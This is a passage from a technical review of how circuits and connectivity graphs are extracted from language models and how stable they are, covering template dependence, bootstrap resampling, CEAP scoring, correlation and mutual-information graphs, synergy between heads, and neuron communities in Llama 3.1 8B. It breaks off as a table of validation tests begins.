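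When the answer is the second name, L9H9 locates it using the "second item in a parallel pair" signal. That can't work when the answer comes first, and L9H9 instead receives signals with vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". These machine-written descriptions are less certain than the measured difference between the signals.

Comparing heads by name can also exaggerate the difference between graphs. L3H2 in one of the two graphs received nearly the same query signals as L4H7 in the other, which suggests that different heads can perform the same function.

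Franco and colleagues compared Pythia-160M's graphs for a prompt about two people "working at the store" and one about two people "commuting to the station". The second prompt contains an extra "to", and one difference between the graphs is an added step, unrelated to names, in which head L4H5 responds to the repeated word.

They also wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese for mGPT, a multilingual model. The graphs separated first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The model used many of the same heads in every language, but the signals were often specific to one language.

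The average distance between two languages' graphs correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how much their syntax differs and at 0.88 with a measure of how distantly they are related. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. However, four languages give only six pairs, which aren't independent, so the correlations are weak evidence of a general pattern.

A method based on contrast prompts also gives different graphs for different templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They used a graph size at which faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also found that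 circuits depended on the template for the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can express the task in countless ways, and that this would also make interventions unreliable. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

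In the agreement data, the templates formed only two groups, so a model might have far fewer circuits than there are templates. That would weaken the argument, which is strongest if new templates keep revealing new circuits. Wu and colleagues note that nobody has a principled way to tell which templates share a circuit, so researchers have to extract the circuits and compare them.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether weight-sparse training makes a model use one circuit for all templates, using the models that Gao and colleagues had trained on code. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. In the quotation-mark task, the two increases were similar, so the sparser models may be reusing a few parts for all tasks.

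### Which prompts end up in the sample

An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt even when the contrast and template stay the same. Méloux and colleagues measured this by patching every edge in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt. On the greater-than task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead of measuring them, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

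Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect is half its average, the standard error over 100 prompts is 5% of the average (50% divided by √100). That is small enough to separate a strong edge from a weak one, but too large to reliably rank two edges with average effects of 1.00 and 0.98. If the cutoff falls between those two, which one enters the graph is largely a matter of chance.

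To see how much the graph changes, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and extracted a circuit from each. They also tried new datasets from the same general source and paraphrased prompts. The averages below cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement:

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Shared edges if each circuit has 100 | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
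|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 72 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 88 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 89 | 15% |

The order is surprising, because two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompts changes the general mechanism less than sampling noise changes individual edges. But the averages aren't fully comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

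A circuit that disagrees with the model on 44% of prompts (last column) is a poor account of the task, however stable it is. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits extracted with different settings had only 3–33 edges. The IOI circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from choosing circuits that are too small to do the task.

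Circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. This is a concern because researchers have studied GPT-2 small the most, but the Llama models are closer to those in use today.

### CEAP: a steadier score

Wu and colleagues trace part of the sampling noise to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient over K steps by the total change in the edge's activity, as if the activity changed by the same amount at every step. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), uses the change that occurred at each step instead. If g_k is the gradient at step k and a_k is the edge's activity there, the two scores are

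EAP-IG = Σ g_k × (a_K − a_0) / K

CEAP = Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. For an edge that carries a vector, one adds up the scores of its entries.

Suppose an edge's activity rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and then stays at 4. The gradient is 1 in the first step and 3 in the second. The edge's real effect is 4, because its activity changes only while the gradient is 1. CEAP gives 1 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 4, but EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. A second edge, whose activity rises steadily from 0 to 4 with a constant gradient of 1.5, has an effect of 6, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although the second has the larger effect.

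Wu and colleagues proved that if the output is a sum of separate branches, exact conductance always ranks the branches by the effect of patching them, while integrated gradients may not. In such a sum, adding up a branch's gradient along its path gives exactly the change in that branch. Later layers in a transformer combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee the correct ranking in a real model.

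The tests of CEAP used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. For each task, they compared the circuits extracted from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, with templates kept separate. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were similarly faithful. CEAP takes about as much computation as EAP-IG, so there is little reason not to use it. Circuits can still differ between templates, because a better way of scoring edges doesn't change which edges the model uses.

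### A stable core in image models

Żukowska and colleagues tested how sample size affects circuits extracted from image classifiers. For each of ten classes, they extracted 20 circuits, each from a different random sample of images of that class, by pruning edges one at a time. They did this with samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images. Circuits for the same class overlapped more with every increase in sample size.

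With 128 images, the Jaccard index between two circuits for the same class was typically 0.6–0.8. Two circuits with 100 edges each would then share 75–89 edges. Of the edges found for a class, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs, so a circuit can have a stable core even when the overlap between runs is moderate. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

The stable edges also reflected what was in the pictures. The cores for different dog breeds overlapped much more with one another than with those for unrelated classes. A bias in the pruning method alone would not explain why the repeated edges follow the similarity between classes.

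Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to redundancy, meaning the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognize a class. They also acknowledge that a small difference early in the pruning can lead to larger differences later. We can't tell from overlap alone whether two different circuits reflect different computations.

### How much one example resembles the next

A graph can be stable across samples even if it describes few of the individual examples well. Li and Subramani therefore extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. They used five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colors, and easier and harder science questions. Each example's circuit contained the 10% of nodes with the highest scores, and the task's circuit contained the nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

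They defined two measures:

reuse = the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is removed

If removing the IOI circuit lowers IOI accuracy by 50 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 48 points on average, the difference is only 2 points. The IOI circuit then contributes to IOI accuracy but is barely specific to that task.

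| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent from example to example but did not distinguish one task from another, whereas neuron circuits varied between examples but did distinguish tasks. IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani tested SAE features only in Gemma 2 2B, where the features behaved much like neurons and were only slightly more consistent.

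For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLPs hurt accuracy more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs from the rest of the model. Boolean logic was the main exception. Its circuit was consistent from one example to the next, but removing it hurt accuracy little more than removing a random set. A head or MLP that keeps appearing in the graphs may therefore not be important to the task.

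Part of the high reuse follows from the choice of nodes. In the two Gemma 2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and only 26 MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of its nodes has 23. If 22 of those are MLPs, any two such circuits share at least 18 MLPs. Circuits in these models would therefore almost inevitably share most of their nodes, whether they came from different examples or different tasks.

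The low reuse of neurons may also be misleading. Ten percent of the neurons is between 23,000 and 35,000, depending on the model, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement. If a task needs so few, most of the neurons in each example's top 10% could be there because of tiny differences in their scores. Even 3.9% of such a circuit is roughly a thousand neurons. Li and Subramani tried smaller circuits, but the smallest still had 1% of the neurons, or more than 2,000.

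For most tasks, removing the nodes that were in that task's circuit but not another's hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive nodes were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 nodes, made up of 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads attended far more to the marker at the start of the text than to the prompt itself, which suggests a general role.

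The choice of scoring method can change the extracted graph more than the choice of task. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. With neurons as nodes, the overlap between methods on one task was 0.16.

The graph also depends on the settings used within one method. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues extracted a greater-than circuit with 28 edges when they replaced activity with its average and summed the scores. When they replaced activity with that from the corrupted prompt instead, they got 16 edges, all among the 28. When they also took the median of the scores instead of the sum, they got ten edges, only three of which were among the 28. All three circuits disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts, so this measure is no basis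 for preferring one of them.

### What an average hides

If a model solves a task in more than one way, averaging combines the graphs. Suppose that half the prompts for a task trigger one mechanism and half trigger another. The effects of four edges might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edge | Effect on the first half | Effect on the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
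| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 |

C has the highest average, although it is not the strongest edge on any prompt. It could be a connection that the model uses for almost any text, like the connections of the MLPs that all six of Li and Subramani's tasks shared. A graph of the top three edges contains A, B and C, which makes A and B look like parts of one mechanism even though no prompt uses both. The graph omits D, which matters on every prompt, because its effects cancel in the average.

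Addition is a real case. Sun divided addition problems for Gemma 2 2B into 64 groups according to the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Linking groups whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

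The number of families depends on the cutoff. At 0.4 there is only one, so the groups have something in common. Most of the families appear as the cutoff rises from 0.58 to 0.79. But a two-dimensional map of the scores, which uses no cutoff, shows the same five families as separate clusters.

The division is also consistent with the model's mistakes. Gemma 2 2B was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, and reversing the lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A model that used one procedure for both orders shouldn't show such a difference. A single graph averaged over all addition problems would hide the division. The evidence is only correlational because Sun didn't test whether the differences between the graphs cause the differences in accuracy.

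### How many inputs to use and what to report

The number of prompts needed depends on the task. The best way to choose it is to extract the graph from increasingly large samples until the overlap stops rising. In Żukowska and colleagues' image classifiers, it was still rising at 128 images. When a score is an average over prompts, halving its standard error takes four times as many prompts, so once only borderline edges are changing, further gains require many more prompts.

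Adding more prompts helps only if they produce similar graphs. Before averaging over several templates, researchers can extract graphs from each one and compare them. If graphs from two templates overlap about as much as graphs from two samples of the same template, pooling the templates is reasonable. If they overlap much less, each template should have its own graph. The same check works for other ways of dividing the prompts, such as by name order in IOI or by number of digits in addition.

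Méloux and colleagues recommend measuring stability by drawing at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 89 shared edges. With EAP, EAP-IG or CEAP, this check takes little extra compute, because one can save each edge's score on each prompt and re-average the saved scores for each sample. A method that prunes edges one at a time, such as ACDC, has to repeat the whole search for each sample.

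The Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the graph. Two random selections of half the edges have an index of about 0.33, while two random selections of 1% have an index of about 0.005. Sun's rank correlation doesn't require choosing a size, but with 79,000 edges it depends heavily on how thousands of edges that hardly matter are ranked.

A high index can also come from edges that appear in every task's graph, so it helps to report the overlap with a graph of the same size extracted with the same method for an unrelated task. If the two overlaps are similar, the stable edges provide little information about the task.

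Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, so a small error on a single prompt can become huge if that output barely changes. On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness was 0.267 away from its ideal value with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 away with a larger one. Before the division, prompts like this one tended to have smaller errors than others. It is therefore better to report the undivided error as well than to discard the circuit.

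Besides the overall index, a published graph can show how often each edge appeared across the bootstrap samples, so readers can distinguish an edge found in 98 of 100 samples from one found in 51.

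## Joining units that are active together across many inputs

The methods described so far score connections prompt by prompt and, if they use many prompts, average the scores. Another approach joins two units if their activity rises and falls together across many inputs, or if they repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. Such a graph doesn't require a contrast prompt or a chosen task. But its edges show statistical association, so an edge between two units doesn't mean that one receives input from the other.

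### Correlation and common drivers

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity in the brain. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, functional connectivity is a statistical association between the activity of two regions, and effective connectivity is the influence of one region on another. *A Path Already Walked*, a proposal for applying these ideas to transformers, matches the first to weights, the second to correlations between activations, and the third to patching or derivatives. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* points out that functional connectivity need not match the wiring, partly because it changes with what a person is doing.

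The usual measure of functional connectivity is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two units' activity follows a straight line. But two units can be correlated because a third one drives both. *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity* tests methods for brain scans on a three-region network in which one region drives the other two.

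Suppose unit A's activity has a variance of 1, and units B and C are each A plus their own independent noise, which also has a variance of 1. A's correlation with each of them is 0.71. Neither B nor C affects the other, but their correlation is 0.5, because each has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. A graph that joins every pair with a correlation above 0.4 would have three edges, including a false one between B and C. None of the edges would have a direction, because correlation is symmetric.

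The fact that one unit is active before another doesn't prove that the first influences the second. In simulations described in *Measuring directed functional connectivity using non-parametric directionality analysis*, two methods for finding the direction of influence gave false arrows when a common signal reached two groups of neurons at different times. Likewise, if unit A in a transformer's first layer drives both B in the third and C in the eighth, but B doesn't influence C, an arrow from B to C would be wrong even though it follows the order of the layers.

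Partial correlation removes the false edge by holding A fixed:

r_BC given A = (r_BC − r_AB r_AC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_AC²)) = (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0

*Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* applies this correction to brain scans. It works only if someone has recorded the driver, which is easier in an artificial network, where every unit is visible. Holding every other unit fixed removes some false edges but adds others. *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* explains that two independent units become dependent when a third unit that they both feed is held fixed. If X, Y and a noise term are independent, each with a variance of 1, and Z is their sum, then X and Y have a correlation of 0 but a partial correlation of −0.5 given Z.

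### Graph probing and hubs

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds correlation graphs for models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, the researchers recorded the hidden state at one layer for every token in about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. They call each entry of this vector a neuron, but the entries are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons inside an MLP. GPT-2 small has 768 of them, so each text gives a graph with 768 nodes and about 295,000 pairs. The weight of the edge between two coordinates is their correlation over the tokens of that text.

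Zheng and colleagues then trained probes, which were either linear or small neural networks, to predict the model's perplexity on the text from the graph. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a low value means that the model predicted the text well. The table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that the probe explained on new texts:

| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, network probe | Graph, linear probe | Graph, network probe |
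|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

With only the strongest 1% of edges, R² was still above 0.6. Middle layers gave the best predictions. The graphs were also better than activations for predicting when an artwork mentioned in the text appeared and where a place is located.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the graph contains much richer information than the activations, which can't be literally true because they calculated the graph from the activations. A graph can, however, preserve information that a shorter summary discards. In the tests on artworks and places, the baseline was the average activation, which doesn't capture how two coordinates vary together. The results show that these joint variations are a good guide to how well the model is predicting a text.

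The graphs had stable hubs, meaning nodes with unusually strong connections overall. Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs for two Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 best-connected coordinates. Nearly 40 of them were hubs in every text. The average graphs for ten academic subjects had correlations above 0.9 with one another, so most of the structure is common to all subjects. Mathematics, physics and engineering were the most alike, with correlations above 0.98, and their correlations with law were below 0.95.

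To test whether hubs matter, Zheng and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models and measured their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the hubs lowered it by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest. If these are shares of each model's original accuracy, the loss may have grown with size just because all five models ended up guessing, which has an expected accuracy of 25%. Falling to 25% is a 45% loss for a model that starts at 46% and a 70% loss for one that starts at 83%.

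These results don't show the routes that information takes. The nodes of each graph are all in the same layer, so they can't read from each other there. They are correlated because earlier heads and neurons write to many coordinates at once, which is the common-driver problem again. The ablation tested nodes rather than edges, and setting a coordinate to zero deletes everything that earlier units wrote there. A hub is therefore an important coordinate in the residual stream, but its edges don't show which units made it important.

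Stability also depends on the model and the method. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used independent component analysis, which splits recorded activity into patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. Each pattern gives a set of MLP outputs that vary together. They extracted ten template sets from a group of texts and looked for them in other texts. They counted two sets as a match when their overlap was more than 0.2 of their union, so two sets of 100 units would need to share only 34.

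Liu and colleagues found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 19 in the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 across news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely than ten patterns can capture. But the counts would be the same if larger models had fewer recurring patterns.

### Mutual information between neurons

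Correlation misses relationships that don't follow a straight line. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X². Y depends entirely on X, but their correlation is 0, because Y is equally high at both ends. Mutual information detects such cases:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers all pairs of values. The result is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about the other, and it is zero only if the two are independent. In this example, it is 0.92 bits.

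*On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Davis, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019) uses mutual information to weight the edges between neurons in consecutive layers. It then groups the neurons into communities and calculates how many of the shortest paths pass through each neuron. In a small network that classifies irises, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were central, because the ReLU kept the other two at zero. Removing many low-information connections did not reduce accuracy much.

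These networks had few neurons, and the computation required grows with the square of a layer's width. Davis and colleagues also multiplied the edges along each path to estimate how much an input feature contributed to an output. Their statistics contradict their report that the result matched the raw mutual information better than two standard methods did. On the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, their method scored 1.0, the maximum, while one of the standard methods scored 0.25.

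Like correlation, mutual information is symmetric and can be high between two neurons only because something else drives both. An edge also doesn't show what the shared information is about. Two neurons may share several bits that are unrelated to the answer.

### Following one message through the network

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) ask which edges carry information about a message M at each step. M could be, for example, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Defining these edges as the ones whose mutual information with M is above zero fails when the information is split between edges.

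Let M and Z be independent variables, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. One edge carries the exclusive-or of M and Z, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. A second edge carries Z. A unit that receives both can recover M by taking the exclusive-or of the two values.

| M | Z | First edge | Second edge | Exclusive-or of the two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
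| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the first edge is 0 or 1, and the same is true for the second edge. Each edge therefore has zero mutual information with M, but the two together determine it. A graph based on the obvious definition would show M disappearing at this step and reappearing at the next.

Venkatesh and colleagues therefore use conditional mutual information, which measures how much an edge adds for someone who already knows what certain other edges carry. By their definition, information about M flows on edge E if

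I(M; E | S) > 0 for some set S of other edges at the same step.

S may be empty. In the example, knowing Z makes the first edge fully informative, so I(M; first edge | Z) is 1 bit.

The definition has to allow conditioning on any subset of the other edges. Conditioning on one edge at a time would miss a case where the first edge mixes M with two coin flips, each carried by a different edge, because recovering M requires both flips. Conditioning on all the other edges at once would miss a case where another edge carries a copy of the first, because the other edges already reveal M and the first adds nothing.

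Venkatesh and colleagues proved that, under this definition, any node whose output depends on M is connected to the input by an unbroken path of edges carrying information about M. Correlation graphs don't guarantee such a path. However, the definition also counts the edge carrying Z as carrying information about M, although Z is a coin flip not computed from M. They accept this because the two edges are statistically interchangeable, so no measure based on observation alone could count one and exclude the other. Flow can therefore begin at a node that receives none, and the total isn't conserved from step to step, so standard results about maximum flow don't apply.

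The number of sets to check doubles with every added edge. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so each head has 2,048 possible sets of other heads. For one of 3,072 neurons, there are too many sets to check them all.

### Does flow predict the effect of removal?

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted the definition to trained networks. They scored each neuron by its largest conditional mutual information with a message, conditioning on every possible set of neurons in its layer, and multiplied this score by the absolute weight of each outgoing edge. One of their networks used age, education and working hours to predict whether a person had a high income. They tracked two messages, the person's true income group and sex, and then removed edges one at a time.

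Removing an edge tended to reduce bias in the output more when the edge had more information flow about sex. On artificial data, gradually weakening the edges and neurons with a high ratio of bias to useful information lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. But the relationship between an edge's flow and the effect of removing it was loose, and these networks had only three hidden neurons. In a network for handwritten digits with five hidden layers of six neurons, an edge's flow predicted the effect of removing it very poorly. The team suggests that a single edge matters little in a network of that size.

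They also give two reasons why flow and effect can differ in principle. A neuron may carry a lot of information about the message M while all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it does nothing. Or a neuron may carry no information about M but act as a gate. For example, suppose a ReLU unit adds M to an independent signal W. When W is 0, the output reveals M, and when W is below −1, the output is always 0. Removing W therefore changes how the output depends on M, even though W carries no information about M.

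### Heads that are informative only together

The exclusive-or example is an extreme case of synergy, which is information available only from two or more sources together. Redundancy is information that either source provides alone. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured both for pairs of attention heads. They had models write 100-token responses, recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token, and calculated a synergy graph and a redundancy graph from these series.

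In several model families, heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic connections, while those in early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. This pattern was absent in Pythia-1B at the start of training and developed gradually. Removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also hurt performance on math problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

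The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle of the model, however, so a comparison with heads chosen at random from all layers can't separate the effect of synergy from that of position. Using only the length of a vector also discards its direction, so a head that writes "Mary" on one token and "John" on the next may appear unchanged. As *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes, a full decomposition over all the heads isn't feasible, so the graph uses pairs and can miss information that appears only when three or more heads combine.

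### Neurons that repeatedly matter together

Two neurons can be active together without either affecting the prediction. In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire published a method that instead joins neurons if they often matter to the same predictions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, applied it to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B:

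1. Run the model on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. At the last token of each, score every neuron by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction.
2. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
3. For each pair of neurons, count the prompts on which both made the list, and compare this number with the number expected by chance. Join the pair if the count is at least 5 and at least 8 standard deviations above chance.
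4. Divide the graph into communities of strongly connected neurons.
5. Test each community by removing neurons on new prompts.

The comparison in step 3 is necessary because two neurons that are often on the list will often be there together by chance. Suppose each of two neurons is on the list for 1% of the 10,000,000 prompts. If they are unrelated, both should be on the list for about 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 prompts. The standard deviation of this count is about √1,000, or 31.6. If both are on the list for 1,300 prompts, the z-score is 300/31.6, or about 9.5, which is high enough to add an edge between them.

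A high z-score isn't the same as a strong association. Two neurons that each make the list on 20% of prompts would be expected to coincide 400,000 times by chance, and about 405,000 coincidences, little more than 1% above that, would be enough for an edge. For two neurons that each make it on 1,000 prompts, the expected number is only 0.1, so five coincidences give a z-score of about 15.

For step 4, Shilov and colleagues grouped the neurons with the Leiden algorithm, using the z-scores as edge weights. A resolution setting determines roughly how strong the average connection within a group has to be, so higher settings give smaller groups. No single setting suits every group, so they pooled the results from six settings. Wang had earlier found communities of heads from weights alone, whereas these edges depend on which neurons mattered on real text. The edges have no direction, so two joined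 neurons may be consecutive steps in a computation or may do the same job in parallel.

### Three tests of a community

Shilov and colleagues tested each community within sets of the layers it spans, changing neurons only at the last token. They made an exception for 17 "always on" neurons, which had been listed on more than 20% of prompts. The table shows the three tests and their results for one community, whose six neurons promote words that start with a vowel after "an". These results come from 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the community had passed on them.

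| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass | Median for "an" | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the community needed? | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Is it enough? | All except the community and "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Are the layers needed? | All except "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 | 0.38 |

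The third test checks that the layers matter, since otherwise the prediction would survive whichever neurons one kept. Keeping only ten of the six layers' 86,016 MLP neurons (the community and four that are always on) preserved most predictions. The community is also specific to prompts ending in "an", which made up 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed. On "Diagnostic services play an", removing the community changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial".

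To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers removed. The average KL divergence was 4.56 with none of the six, 0.68 with only the one in the highest layer, and 0.06 with all six. Removing any single one of the six, including the one in the highest layer, left the divergence below 0.07. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. In a community that copies words from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

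This is good evidence that the "an" neurons work as a group. But the tests leave the MLP neurons in all other layers and every attention head in place, so they show only that these six neurons can supply what their layers contribute. The model may still need the other components to choose a word after "an".

### How much of the model the communities cover

At least one community passed all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. No single resolution setting gave a share above 5.7%.

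Some of these passes are due to chance, since many communities are tested several times on different sets of layers. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities. They kept each community's size and layers fixed, as well as the number of communities each neuron belonged to. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.9%. The grouping therefore matters, but a substantial part of the headline figure doesn't depend on it.

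The same run compared ways of choosing the neurons in step 1. Choosing them by activation alone gave a coverage of 2.5–2.7%, slightly worse than the shuffled communities, while choosing them by gradient alone gave 6.3%. This is the clearest evidence here against graphs of plain co-activity, because only the score used to choose the neurons changed.

A language model sorted the communities from one resolution setting by function:

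| Function | Share of covered prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing or promoting one token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Recalling facts, copying from the prompt or calculating | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

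These labels may be wrong or too broad, but most of the behaviours are simple and frequent. In one exception, removing a 42-neuron community made the model complete "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training forms small dedicated groups of neurons for common computations that need precise answers, and note that common behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

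The low coverage fits with Li and Subramani's finding that neuron circuits share little from one example to the next. However, another method could reach higher coverage. This one analyzes only the last token, so it can't find a group that works across several positions. It also puts each neuron in a single community at each resolution, even if the neuron takes part in several computations.

### Choosing what counts as chance

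Shuffling the communities produces a null model, a random version of the graph that keeps some of its properties. *A Path Already Walked* argues that claims about the overall shape of a transformer's graph mean little without one. It asks researchers to state what the nodes are, how effects become edges, which prompts they used, what the null model preserves and what behaviour the graph should predict. It reports no new experiments.

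One such claim concerns small-world graphs, in which a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other while paths between distant nodes stay short. The usual measure is

σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

where C is the degree of clustering, L is the average path length and the other two values come from random graphs. Suppose a graph of attention heads has a C of 0.4 and an L of 2, and random graphs with the same number of edges have a C of 0.1 and an L of 2. Then σ is 4, which looks impressive. But if heads in nearby layers are usually similar, random graphs that preserve this tendency might have a C of 0.35, and σ would fall to 1.1. (These numbers are invented.)

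*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which relates small-world structure to reasoning performance, joins heads whose query activations are similar while the model writes its answer. It addresses part of this problem by keeping a fixed share of the strongest pairs, so every graph has the same density. *A Path Already Walked* recommends null models that also preserve the order of the layers and each node's number of connections. For hubs like those of Zheng and colleagues, it proposes testing whether the hubs connect to one another more than they do in random graphs with equally well-connected nodes.

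Communities need a separate test, because a clustering algorithm can divide a graph into groups even when the groups are meaningless. The proposal is to compare communities with functions that researchers have labelled independently, such as induction or copying, and to reject them if they match no better than chance. The proposed first experiment would use attention heads as nodes and patching effects as directed edges, with the graph's density fixed before anyone measures its shape. A measure of shape would fail if it were no higher than in the random graphs, or if it predicted the model's behaviour no better than a count of the components.

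## Testing an extracted graph

Every extraction method returns a graph, even if the graph doesn't match how the model works. Researchers use five main tests to check a graph, and a wrong graph can pass any of them.

| Test | What passing shows | How a wrong graph can pass |
|---|---|---|
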